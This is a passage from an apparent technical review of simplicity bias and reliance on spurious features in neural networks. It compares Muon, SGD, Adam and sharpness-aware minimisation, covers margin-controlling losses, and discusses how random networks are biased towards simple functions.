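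The experiments are more relevant to spurious features. In one, a network had to tell digits below 5 from the others, and the background colour matched the class in 99% of training images. With Muon, accuracy on images with the opposite colour was higher than with normalised momentum or a sign-based optimiser, especially early in training. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that the strongest directions in the images corresponded to colour, as with the bright pixel, and that the shape of the digits lay in weaker ones.

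They also trained a ResNet-34 on MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit indicating the correct class in 95% of training images. Muon beat SGD throughout training on both worst-group accuracy and decoded accuracy. Adam was behind Muon early on but finished at about the same level. With pretrained networks, Muon again beat SGD on CelebA and MultiNLI, but Adam roughly matched Muon on CelebA given enough training and did better than Muon on MultiNLI.

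Adam gave similar final results, so these experiments don't show that equalising directions works better than equalising individual weights. They may also understate the effect of orthogonalising, because Vasudeva and colleagues used only one Newton–Schulz iteration per step, which brings the singular values closer together but does not make them equal. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss made learning more balanced than Muon did, but it requires group labels.

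### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested a different kind of robustness in larger networks. They trained image networks on ImageNet and language models on web text, tuning the learning rate for each optimiser. They then corrupted the test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion, and the test text with typing errors. To measure transfer, they froze the image networks and fitted a new linear classifier for another task, such as recognising 102 kinds of flower.

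| Network | Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | corrupted images, accuracy | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| Small vision transformer | corrupted images, accuracy | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |
| ResNet-18 | flowers, accuracy | 84.76% | 82.80% | 85.84% |
| Small vision transformer | flowers, accuracy | 84.69% | 84.57% | 85.99% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | text with typing errors, perplexity | not tested | 39.70 | 37.89 |
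| GPT-2, 354 million weights | text with typing errors, perplexity | not tested | 33.64 | 31.92 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Muon has the best result in every row, although its lead over SGD on corrupted images is only 0.3 points for the ResNet-18. The results tables don't give accuracy on clean images, so we can't tell whether Muon's networks lose less accuracy when the images are corrupted or are just more accurate to begin with.

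Neither test involves a spurious feature, because blur and typing errors make the input harder to read but do not point to a wrong label. A network could tolerate both and still classify waterbirds by their background.

Ruan and colleagues also prove a theorem about classes that form blocks, as breeds of dog do. Each input has one component of strength $a$ that it shares with the other $n-1$ classes in its block, and another of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. Let $\rho$ be how strongly the trained outputs separate the blocks, divided by how strongly they separate classes within a block. For spectral gradient descent and for sign descent, which stands in for Adam, it is

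$$\rho_{\text{spectral}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{sign}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a = b$ and 100 classes per block, the ratios are about 10 and 101. Gradient descent's ratio also starts at 101 by the same formulas, and the theorem shows that it stays above the spectral ratio until the loss is extremely small. At equal training loss, a lower ratio gives a larger average logit margin. Comparing at equal loss avoids the problem of unequal step lengths in the theorems of Vasudeva and colleagues. But the shared component is never misleading in this model, so the result is about balance between two useful features.

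The theorem also predicts a higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions the outputs use. In the hidden layers of the vision transformer, the average effective rank was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* also reports higher ranks with Muon than with Adam, in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. Muon's accuracy was higher too, but the loss surface curved more sharply around its solutions.

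Ruan and colleagues interpret high effective rank as a sign of richer features, while Dragutinović and colleagues interpret it as a sign of memorisation in the routing task. Both can be right, because four directions are enough for the routing rule, but a network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object probably benefits from many more. Rank alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned the right features.

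### Language models trained with Muon

Developers already use Muon for large language models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to Ruan and colleagues. Their own comparisons stop at 354 million weights, with a single run at that size. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions called Alpaca, the smaller GPT-2 had a perplexity of 15.12 when pretrained with Muon and 16.25 when pretrained with Adam. The gain was smaller for the larger model, which had a perplexity of 12.23 with Muon and 12.53 with Adam.

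Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on simple stories and found that the models learned both rare and common words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam. But Dragutinović and colleagues cite a study by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Better prediction of rare words and greater memorisation could both result from learning weak directions quickly. These measurements do not show whether the models rely less on spurious features.

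Adam is the practical alternative to Muon for language models. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train GPT-style models effectively. SGD extrapolated on the cycle task, but Adam failed it, as Muon did, so a developer who switches from Adam to Muon may not lose that kind of extrapolation.

### Equal learning and robustness

The experiments that favour SGD and those that favour Muon differ mainly in whether the strongest feature is the useful one.

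| Experiment | Strongest feature | Measurement | Better optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with a dim pixel | digit (core) | accuracy without the pixel | SGD |
| Digit with a bright pixel | pixel (spurious) | accuracy without the pixel | Muon |
| Coloured digits | colour (spurious) | accuracy with the opposite colour | Muon, mainly early |
| Routing | shared rule | unseen pairings | SGD over spectral gradient descent |
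| Cycle, basic transformer | probably the shared rule | unseen skip | SGD |

The corruption and transfer tests do not fit in this table because they have no single core feature to compare with a spurious one. Vasudeva and colleagues found Muon's largest gains early in training, so a comparison at the end can make Muon look much less useful.

A network can therefore stop learning features sequentially without becoming more robust. The Muon network trained with a dim pixel resembles hypothetical network A, since it encoded both features but usually followed the spurious one when they disagreed. SGD learned the strongest feature first, which protected the network from the dim pixel but made it vulnerable to the bright one.

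Shah and colleagues' slabs would be a harder test for Muon than any of these datasets. A slab has no linear correlation with the label, so its direction is hard to distinguish from noise in the early gradients, and Muon would amplify both.

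## Sharpness-aware minimisation

Before each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to improve accuracy on new data. Later work found that it also slows the learning of strong features, which gives weaker ones time to catch up. In the models researchers have analysed, this mostly delays simplicity bias. In real networks, the best evidence is a modest improvement in what the hidden layers encode.

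### A step uphill before each step down

The sharpness of a solution is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from it. Foret and colleagues look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon).$$

Finding the worst point within the radius $\rho$ would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step of length $\rho$ along the gradient. It then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights:

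$$\tilde w_t = w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w_t).$$

Each update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the training time.

In an example with a single weight, two minima both have a loss of zero. The loss is $5w^2$ near the sharp minimum and $0.5w^2$ near the flat one, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst nearby loss is 0.05 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 settles at either minimum, but SAM with the same learning rate bounces around both. Near the sharp minimum, SAM starting from $w = 0.1$ computes the gradient uphill at 0.2, which is 2, and steps to $-0.1$, then steps back. Near the flat minimum, it bounces only between about 0.005 and $-0.005$. The larger bounces can carry the weight out of a narrow valley.

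### Holding back the strong feature

None of this mentions features, but the uphill step affects them unequally. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, two features with scales of 4 and 1 each had their own pair of weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed SAM in this kind of network. Once the factor common to all features is divided out, a feature of scale $\mu$ grows at the relative rate

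$$2\mu\left(1-\frac{\rho\mu}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. The uphill step shrinks each weight by the fraction $\rho\mu/n$, so it holds back the strong feature most.

If both features' contributions to the logit margin start at 0.001, then $n$ starts at 0.1. Following the equations from there, with very small steps, gives these results:

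| Radius $\rho$ | Strong feature's initial growth rate | Weak feature's initial growth rate | Weak contribution when the strong one reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient descent) | 8 | 2 | 0.0084 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.010 |
| 0.03 | −1.6 | 1.4 | about 0.9 |
| 0.1 | −24 | 0 | both shrink to zero |

At a radius of 0.03, the strong feature shrinks at first while the weak one grows. The weak feature stays ahead until each contributes about 0.5, and then the strong one overtakes it. The useful range is narrow, since a radius a third as large has almost no effect and one about three times as large stops the network from learning.

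The strong feature overtakes the weak one because $n$ grows during training, so the correction $\rho\mu/n$ fades. Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero and the relative sizes of the coefficients settle, SAM ends with the same proportions as gradient descent, which in this example means the strong feature alone. SAM therefore delays the bias here, although real training stops after a finite time and can keep some of the weak feature's gain. In a one-layer linear model, SAM reaches the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent.

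A variant that moves every weight uphill by the same amount can change which feature the network ends up using. In a two-layer network, any feature whose initial weights are smaller than $\rho$ disappears, and the network uses the strongest one left. If the strong feature starts below $\rho$ and the weak one above it, the network uses only the weak feature. Because the outcome depends on the initial weights, this is not a reliable way to learn complex features.

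Learning weak features does not always help, as the experiments with Muon and a dim pixel showed. Moon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and mapped which pixels influenced their predictions. Networks trained with gradient descent relied mainly on the strokes of the digit, while those trained with SAM relied more on the background.

### A line and a spiral

The features in that model differ only in strength. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, used one feature that a straight line can separate and another that forms two interleaved spirals. Each predicts every label. Their network processes the two features separately and adds the results, so its score is

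$$v_{\text{easy}}\Phi_{\text{easy}}(x) + v_{\text{hard}}\Phi_{\text{hard}}(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the hidden layers' output for each feature and $v$ is its weight in the last layer. They also simplified SAM so that the uphill step changes only the last layer.

Suppose both last-layer weights are 1, and for a positive example the hidden outputs are 3 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one. The logit margin is 4. An uphill step of length 0.32 lowers the weights to about 0.7 and 0.9. The hidden layers receive gradients through these weights, so they now learn the easy feature more slowly than the hard one. The margin also drops to 3, which raises the example's gradient weight from 0.018 to 0.047. The easy feature had almost eliminated this example's contribution to learning, so the increase directly weakens gradient starvation.

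SGD learned the line but represented the spiral poorly. The simplified SAM learned both, and the spiral's error fell as the radius increased. Springer and colleagues then imposed each effect separately on ordinary SGD. Each improved the representation of the spiral by a similar amount, and together they matched SAM. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a network designed to keep the features separate. In an ordinary network, one hidden unit can respond to both features, so holding back the easy one may hold back the other too. The improvement also shrank with very large batches.

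### What the hidden layers encode

Springer and colleagues measured decoded accuracy separately for each feature, in ordinary networks and in networks trained with the full method. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MNIST-CIFAR and a similar dataset that pairs digits with pictures of clothes. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates, which were averaged over four runs.

| Data | Feature | SGD | SAM |
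|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird (core) | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| Waterbirds | background (spurious) | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| CelebA | hair colour (core) | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | gender (spurious) | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | photograph | 87.3% | 89.8% |
| Digits and clothes | digit | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| Digits and clothes | clothes | 88.4% | 89.5% |

SAM matched or beat SGD on every feature. Springer and colleagues call a feature hard if SGD encodes it less well than the other, and on Waterbirds and CelebA the hard feature is the spurious one. The largest gain for a hard feature, 5.8 points, is for gender in a task about hair colour. Such gains are useful when nobody knows in advance which feature a later task will need, which is the case Springer and colleagues have in mind, but they are not the same as robustness to a spurious feature.

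The gains for the Waterbirds background and for clothes are within the spread between runs. SAM also had a larger hyperparameter search. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the search covered four learning rates for SGD, and the same four combined with four radii for SAM.

On MNIST-CIFAR, sharpness-aware minimisation improved the network's encoding of the photograph by 2.5 points. Networks trained with SGD already encoded it fairly well, even though the digit predicted every training label. A network could encode the photograph better and still classify by the digit alone.

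They also trained networks on several visual domains, then refitted the last layer on labelled images from a held-out domain, so this test also measures what the hidden layers encode. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, SAM improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

### Later, and closer together

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) compares the two optimisers in a two-layer convolutional network that cubes its hidden values. In the paper's simulation, every image contains a weak feature with a scale of 0.2, and 90% also contain a strong feature with a scale of 1. Because the network cubes its hidden values, a feature's early growth is proportional to the cube of its scale, multiplied by the share of images that contain it. From equal starting weights, the strong feature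 therefore grows about 112 times faster.

They prove that gradient descent and SAM both learn the strong feature while the weak one is still near its initial size, but that SAM takes longer. They also prove that the gap between the two features is smaller under SAM than under gradient descent at every step early in training.

The smaller gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because an optimiser that learned both features at half speed would also have a smaller gap at any given step. In the simulation, the network began learning the strong feature quickly at about step 250 with gradient descent and step 450 with SAM, so much of the early difference is due to delay. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would avoid this problem. The later part of the run is more convincing, because from about step 500 the SAM network had learned more of the weak feature than the gradient descent network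 but had still learned less of the strong one, which a uniform slowdown cannot explain.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SAM still has a simplicity bias, though less than gradient descent. They then tried to get the same benefit by changing the training data. Their method trains a network briefly, splits each class into two clusters by the network's outputs, duplicates the examples in the cluster with the higher loss, and restarts training. On Waterbirds, SAM improved performance on a balanced test set by 6.21%, and duplicating examples improved it by 5.8%. Unlike decoded accuracy, these figures measure the network's own predictions. The results suggest that SAM reduces reliance on the background, but that duplicating examples once achieves nearly as much without a new optimiser.

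### Fewer directions in the hidden layers

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained with SAM use fewer directions in their hidden layers, although one might expect more if SAM makes networks learn more features. They defined a layer's feature rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in its outputs. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, the rank fell steadily as SAM's radius grew, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. With a variant of SAM on CIFAR-10, increasing the radius reduced the rank from 5,048 to 4,383, while test error fell from 7.29% to 6.38% and then rose to 10.64%.

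For a small radius, SAM approximately minimises

$$L + \rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert.$$

In a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, the gradient is larger when more hidden units are active, so the penalty pushes active units towards zero. Units the network does not need can then switch off for every training example. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed this in a network with 100 hidden units trained to imitate one with three. At the largest radius, only 10 units were ever active, and the rank, measured as the number of directions needed to explain 99.99% of the variance, fell from 19 to 4. The weights also grew, so SAM was not acting like weight decay. In transformers, the drop in rank came mainly from the attention layers, with no comparable loss of active units.

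The theory of flat minima also links flatness to simplicity. In their theorem on label-noise SGD, described earlier, Gatmiry and colleagues showed that all hidden units compute the same linear function on the training examples in the flattest solutions. They extend this conclusion to SAM with batches of one example, because earlier work showed that this form of SAM penalises the same kind of sharpness. A network that reached such a solution would have a stronger simplicity bias as measured by linear pieces, whereas Springer and colleagues found the opposite with the spiral. But the theorem applies only to data with at least as many input dimensions as examples, and the spiral data had 300 examples in four dimensions.

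A network can learn features more evenly and still have a lower rank, because rank counts directions regardless of what they encode. Suppose one network has ten hidden directions, nine for variations in the shape of a digit and one that encodes the photograph badly. Another has two, one for the digit and one that encodes the photograph well. The second network has a lower rank, but the photograph can be decoded from it more accurately.

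The measurements also come from different layers. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly report the rank in the middle of the network, while Springer and colleagues decode from the last hidden layer. At the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank converged to 10 (one direction per class) with ordinary training and ended slightly higher with SAM.

The two effects could still conflict when a simple feature predicts every label. The units that encode the complex feature are then unnecessary for fitting the training data, and SAM might switch them off. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit predicts every label, but SAM still encoded the photograph slightly better than SGD. Any loss from switching off units therefore did not outweigh the gain at the radius Springer and colleagues chose.

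## Whether the bias comes from the loss

When a model can separate the training data perfectly, cross-entropy does not determine which features it uses. Increasing the weights can always lower the loss further, so no set of weights is best, and many different solutions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The optimiser determines which of these solutions the model moves towards during training. However, cross-entropy also keeps falling as the logit margins grow. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this is why networks rely on spurious features even when the core feature determines the label.

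### Many ways to reach zero loss

Take a linear model with two features that always match the label, one with a scale of 4 and the other with a scale of 1. The logit margin is $z = 4w_1 + w_2$ on every example. The loss goes to zero as the weights grow in any direction with $4w_1 + w_2 > 0$, so the model can use either feature alone or both.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. This is the direction of the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length that gives every example a logit margin of at least 1. Adam instead keeps the largest single weight small (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and Muon keeps the largest singular value small (the spectral norm). Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth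 Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit the Adam result to Zhang and colleagues (2024) and the Muon result to Fan and colleagues (2025).

| Optimiser | Weights that give a margin of 1 | Strong feature's share | Weak feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4/17 and 1/17 | 94% | 6% |
| Adam | 1/5 and 1/5 | 80% | 20% |
| Muon | 4/17 and 1/17 | 94% | 6% |

Muon matches gradient descent here because a weight matrix with a single row has only one singular value, which equals the row's norm. All three models use the same loss, so the difference between them comes from the optimiser. But all three follow the strong feature when the two features conflict.

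If we add one training example on which the strong feature points to the wrong label, the weights must satisfy both $4w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$ and $-4w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$. By all three measures, the smallest weights that do so are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. A single exception is therefore enough to make every optimiser in the table drop the strong feature in the limit, as long as the model has no other way to fit the exception.

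### From linear models to networks

Gronich and Vardi extended these results to some nonlinear networks trained on two classes, proving that the weights converge to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. The margin is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm for gradient descent with momentum, the $\ell_\infty$ norm for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. A network can meet these conditions without having the largest possible margin, because the problem of maximising the margin may have many local optima.

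The theorem assumes that the output is a smooth function of the weights, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLUs. Multiplying every weight by $c$ must multiply the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L \ge 1$. Training must use the whole dataset at every step, and the steps must be infinitely small. The learning rate must fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, or $1/\sqrt t$ when $L = 2$, while its sum over time stays infinite. The theorem also assumes, but does not prove, that the weights stay away from zero and settle on a direction that classifies every training example correctly. For Muon, the orthogonalisation must also be exact.

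For Adam, the learning rate must also never rise, $\beta_1$ must not exceed $\beta_2$, every weight must have a non-zero gradient at the start, and the constant $\epsilon$ must be left out. If $\epsilon$ is kept, it eventually outweighs the average squared gradient, because cross-entropy gradients shrink towards zero as the margins grow, and Adam then behaves much like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues (2021) kept $\epsilon$ in their analysis and arrived at the $\ell_2$ margin instead. Gronich and Vardi defend leaving it out on the grounds that it is usually negligible throughout real training.

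They tested the theorem by training two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Each optimiser reached a larger margin, measured in its own norm, than optimisers with a different norm did, and this also held for ordinary ReLUs. The experiment shows that the optimiser changes the solution. It did not compare a simple feature with a complex one, so it does not show whether the optimiser changes how much a network relies on simple features.

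### When the largest margin favours the spurious feature

Puli and colleagues study a linear model whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and many coordinates of random noise. The core feature always equals the label and has a scale of 1. The spurious feature has a scale of $B$ and is wrong on $k$ of the $n$ training examples. The model can fit those $k$ examples using the noise coordinates instead of the core feature.

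Using the core feature alone takes one weight of 1, so the squared length of the weights is 1. The alternative is to put a weight of $1/B$ on the spurious feature, which gives a margin of $+1$ where the feature is right and $-1$ on the exceptions. Each exception then needs another 2 from the noise. With $d$ coordinates, an example's noise has a squared length of about $d$, so adding $2/d$ times that noise to the weights (with the sign of the label) raises its margin by about 2 and adds $4/d$ to the squared length. The total is

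$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B = 10$, $d = 800$ and 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples, this comes to 0.06. Chance overlaps between the examples' noise raise it to roughly 0.3 by a simple estimate. This is still well below 1, so memorising the exceptions needs a smaller weight norm than using the core feature.

Puli and colleagues' theorem also covers mixtures of these solutions. If $n$ is large, the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, and $d$ and $B$ are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one. It is right on at most half of new exceptions, because the memorised noise does not help there. The result holds even with fewer weights than examples, so the bias does not require excess weights. But the theorem does not specify its constants, so it is hard to tell which datasets it covers.

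Changing the norm would not help in this example. If we ignore overlaps, memorisation requires a weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature and about 0.01 on each noise coordinate, so its largest weight is 0.1, while using the core feature requires a weight of 1. The $\ell_\infty$ margin therefore favours memorisation even more strongly, because the noise is spread over many coordinates.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates and $B = 10$. The spurious feature predicted the label correctly in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, but test accuracy stayed below 40%. This is clear evidence that the model relied on the spurious feature, but weaker evidence for the margin explanation. With about 100 training examples where the spurious feature is wrong, the formula above gives 1.34, which is more than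 the core feature needs. This rough calculation suggests that the model may still have been far from its limiting direction.

### Losses that make the margins equal

A spurious feature raises the margin on most examples and lowers it on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear model has fewer weights than examples and gives every example exactly the same margin, it must use the core feature alone. They therefore propose losses that are smallest at a moderate margin, which they call margin control. One of them, the stitched loss, equals the usual loss up to a threshold $u$ and then turns back up:

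$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases}\ln(1+e^{-z}) & z \le u\\ \ln(1+e^{-(2u-z)}) & z > u.\end{cases}$$

Another margin-control loss, the damped loss, replaces the logit $z$ in the usual loss with $z$ times a factor that shrinks as $z$ grows. The other two add a penalty on large logits, either $\log(1 + z^2)$ or $z^2$. On the linear data, margin control brought test accuracy to about 100%.

They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs. "With groups" means they used group labels to choose the hyperparameters and stopping point, and "without" means they used only class labels.

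| Loss | CelebA, with groups | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with groups | Waterbirds, without | CivilComments, with groups | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared logit penalty | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Damped | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
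| Stitched | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 66.0% |

Every new loss beats cross-entropy in every column. The gains with group labels are less impressive when compared with a broader hyperparameter search by Idrissi and colleagues, in which ordinary training beat all four new losses on Waterbirds and came within about three points of the best one on CelebA. The new losses also had extra hyperparameters to tune, including separate settings for each class. Their clearest advantage is without group labels, when there is little to guide tuning, and they gained between 13 and 19 points on CelebA in that setting.

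The learning rate and weight decay mattered much less with the new losses. On CelebA, only two of eight combinations of these settings brought cross-entropy above 60%, while every new loss stayed above 70% with all eight. However, each new loss's own hyperparameters were retuned for each combination. The best cross-entropy run combined a larger learning rate with weight decay and stopped after 13 passes, when the loss was about 0.4 on both the exceptions and the other examples. Puli and colleagues infer that large values of these settings make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing, and so have an effect similar to margin control. Their evidence is loss curves from two runs, not a controlled test.

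### Why penalising the logits helps weak features

The squared penalty comes from *Gradient Starvation*, where Pezeshki and colleagues call it spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's output:

$$\ln(1+e^{-z}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}z^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is smallest at a margin of about 1.63. Beyond that point, raising the margin increases the objective.

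The derivation again treats the network as linear in its weights. Suppose feature $j$ has strength $s_j$ and contributes a response $r_j$ to the outputs. Producing this response takes a weight of $r_j/s_j$, so weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}r_j^2/s_j^2$. For features of strength 4 and 1, the penalty for the same response is 16 times as large for the weak feature. The logit penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}r_j^2$ for either one. The strengths disappear from the objective, so making one feature stronger no longer reduces the best response to another.

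Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured digits. The colour usually matched the label in training but indicated the wrong label in 90% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with cross-entropy to 68.4% with the penalty, while errors in the labels capped the accuracy achievable from shape at 75%. The penalised network still used colour. When shown colour without a digit, it did as badly as the ordinary network, with 9.4% accuracy, but it was much less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. They acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test environment, so the result shows that the penalty can produce such a network, but not that one could find it without test labels.

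On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The variant uses a separate strength and target for each class, and Pezeshki and colleagues chose all four values by worst-group performance. They state that the penalised runs used Adam but do not name the baseline's optimiser, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the loss. Puli and colleagues used Adam and tuned with group labels for both losses in their comparison, and the gain on CelebA was under nine points.

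### Large margins and small margins

Puli and colleagues argue that networks rely on spurious features because training favours large margins, but Shah and colleagues find that networks with simplicity bias have small margins. As with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the disagreement comes from measuring different margins. Shah and colleagues measure the distance from the inputs to the decision boundary, while Puli and colleagues measure the logit margin for weights of a given size. A nonlinear network can have large logit margins and a small input margin, because its logits can rise steeply on either side of a boundary that passes close to the inputs.

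In a linear model, the logit margin divided by the length of the weights is the distance to the boundary, so the two definitions of margin are the same. The papers still do not conflict, because their data differ. In the example with 10 exceptions, using the core feature alone puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from every training input, while using the spurious feature with memorised noise puts it about 4 away, if overlaps are ignored. The spurious feature's large scale therefore gives it the larger input margin too. But on the slabs, a larger input margin requires combining features.

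Penalising large logits can increase the input margin. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then slightly altered each test image to cause errors. Accuracy on the altered images was 30.1% with cross-entropy and 67.7% with the penalty. Accuracy on the original images was about 93% with both.

### What a better loss shows about the cause

If changing only the loss reduces the bias, the old loss contributed to it. The old loss may not have been the whole cause, though, because a different optimiser might also have reduced the bias.

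In the linear example where both features are always right, the logit penalty doesn't change each feature's share of the margin, because every solution with the best value of $4w_1 + w_2$ is equally good, including solutions that use only one feature. The shares still depend on the optimiser: starting from zero, gradient descent gives the strong feature 94% of the margin and sign descent gives it 80%. In the example with 10 exceptions, the penalty does matter, because the penalised objective has a single minimum, which uses only the core feature. Every optimiser that reaches it gives the same answer.

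This also suggests a limit to margin control. In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, the digit predicts every label, so a network could give all examples the same margin without using the photograph. A straight line also separated the two crescents, but there the penalty helped where switching to Adam had not, probably because a straight boundary gives points near the gap smaller margins than distant points. Large networks can also equalise the training margins in many ways, including by memorising, so something other than equal margins must then select the solution, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge.

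Work from 2025 and 2026 with other losses also suggests that cross-entropy is not the only cause. In *The Rich and the Simple*, gradient descent ignored a useful feature even under a linear loss. On Dragutinović and colleagues' cycle task, SGD needed squared error to succeed and Muon failed even with it, so success depended on both the loss and the optimiser.

Puli and colleagues used only Adam and AdamW on the image and text datasets, so their gains may depend on that choice. Training networks from random weights on MNIST-CIFAR with SGD and Adam, each with and without the logit penalty, would test this. If the digit were wrong in a few per cent of the training images, measuring how accurately the photograph's class can be decoded from the hidden layers would show whether the penalty makes those layers encode the photograph or only makes the last layer use it more.

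## Whether the bias is already in the network before training

In common architectures, a network with random weights usually computes a simple function of its input. If most settings of the weights give simple functions, most settings that fit the training data probably do too, so almost any training method would find a simple function. On this account, neither SGD nor cross-entropy causes simplicity bias, and replacing them would change little. The evidence supports this account fairly well as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, but it bears much less directly on which of two predictive features a network will use.

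### Sixteen functions of two inputs

The effect already appears in a network small enough to work out exactly. The network takes two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and has two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sign of the result. If we draw every weight and bias uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, the sixteen possible functions have these probabilities:

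| Function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 20.0% |
| Copies or reverses one input | 4 | 5.3% |
| Singles out one of the four input pairs, as AND and OR do | 8 | 4.8% |
| Depends on whether the inputs differ (XOR and its reverse) | 2 | 0.4% |

A constant is about 51 times as likely as XOR, which is $+1$ only when the inputs differ. XOR is rare because all three units have to cooperate. The output unit combines its inputs in an AND-like way half the time. For each such combination, only two assignments of functions to the hidden units produce XOR, and each hidden unit computes the function it needs with probability $1/16$:

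$$\frac12 \times 2 \times \frac1{16} \times \frac1{16} = \frac1{256}.$$

Suppose the training data give XOR's labels for every input pair except the one where both inputs are $-1$. Only XOR and NAND (the reverse of AND) fit these labels. If we keep drawing random weights until the network fits them, we get NAND about 92% of the time and XOR 8%. This procedure uses no gradients, yet it usually produces NAND, the simpler function.

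### Seven inputs and a thousand photographs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated such probabilities for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven inputs allow $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In samples of up to ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the $r$-th most common function closely followed

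$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws can measure only about ten orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs considerably. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory,

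$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

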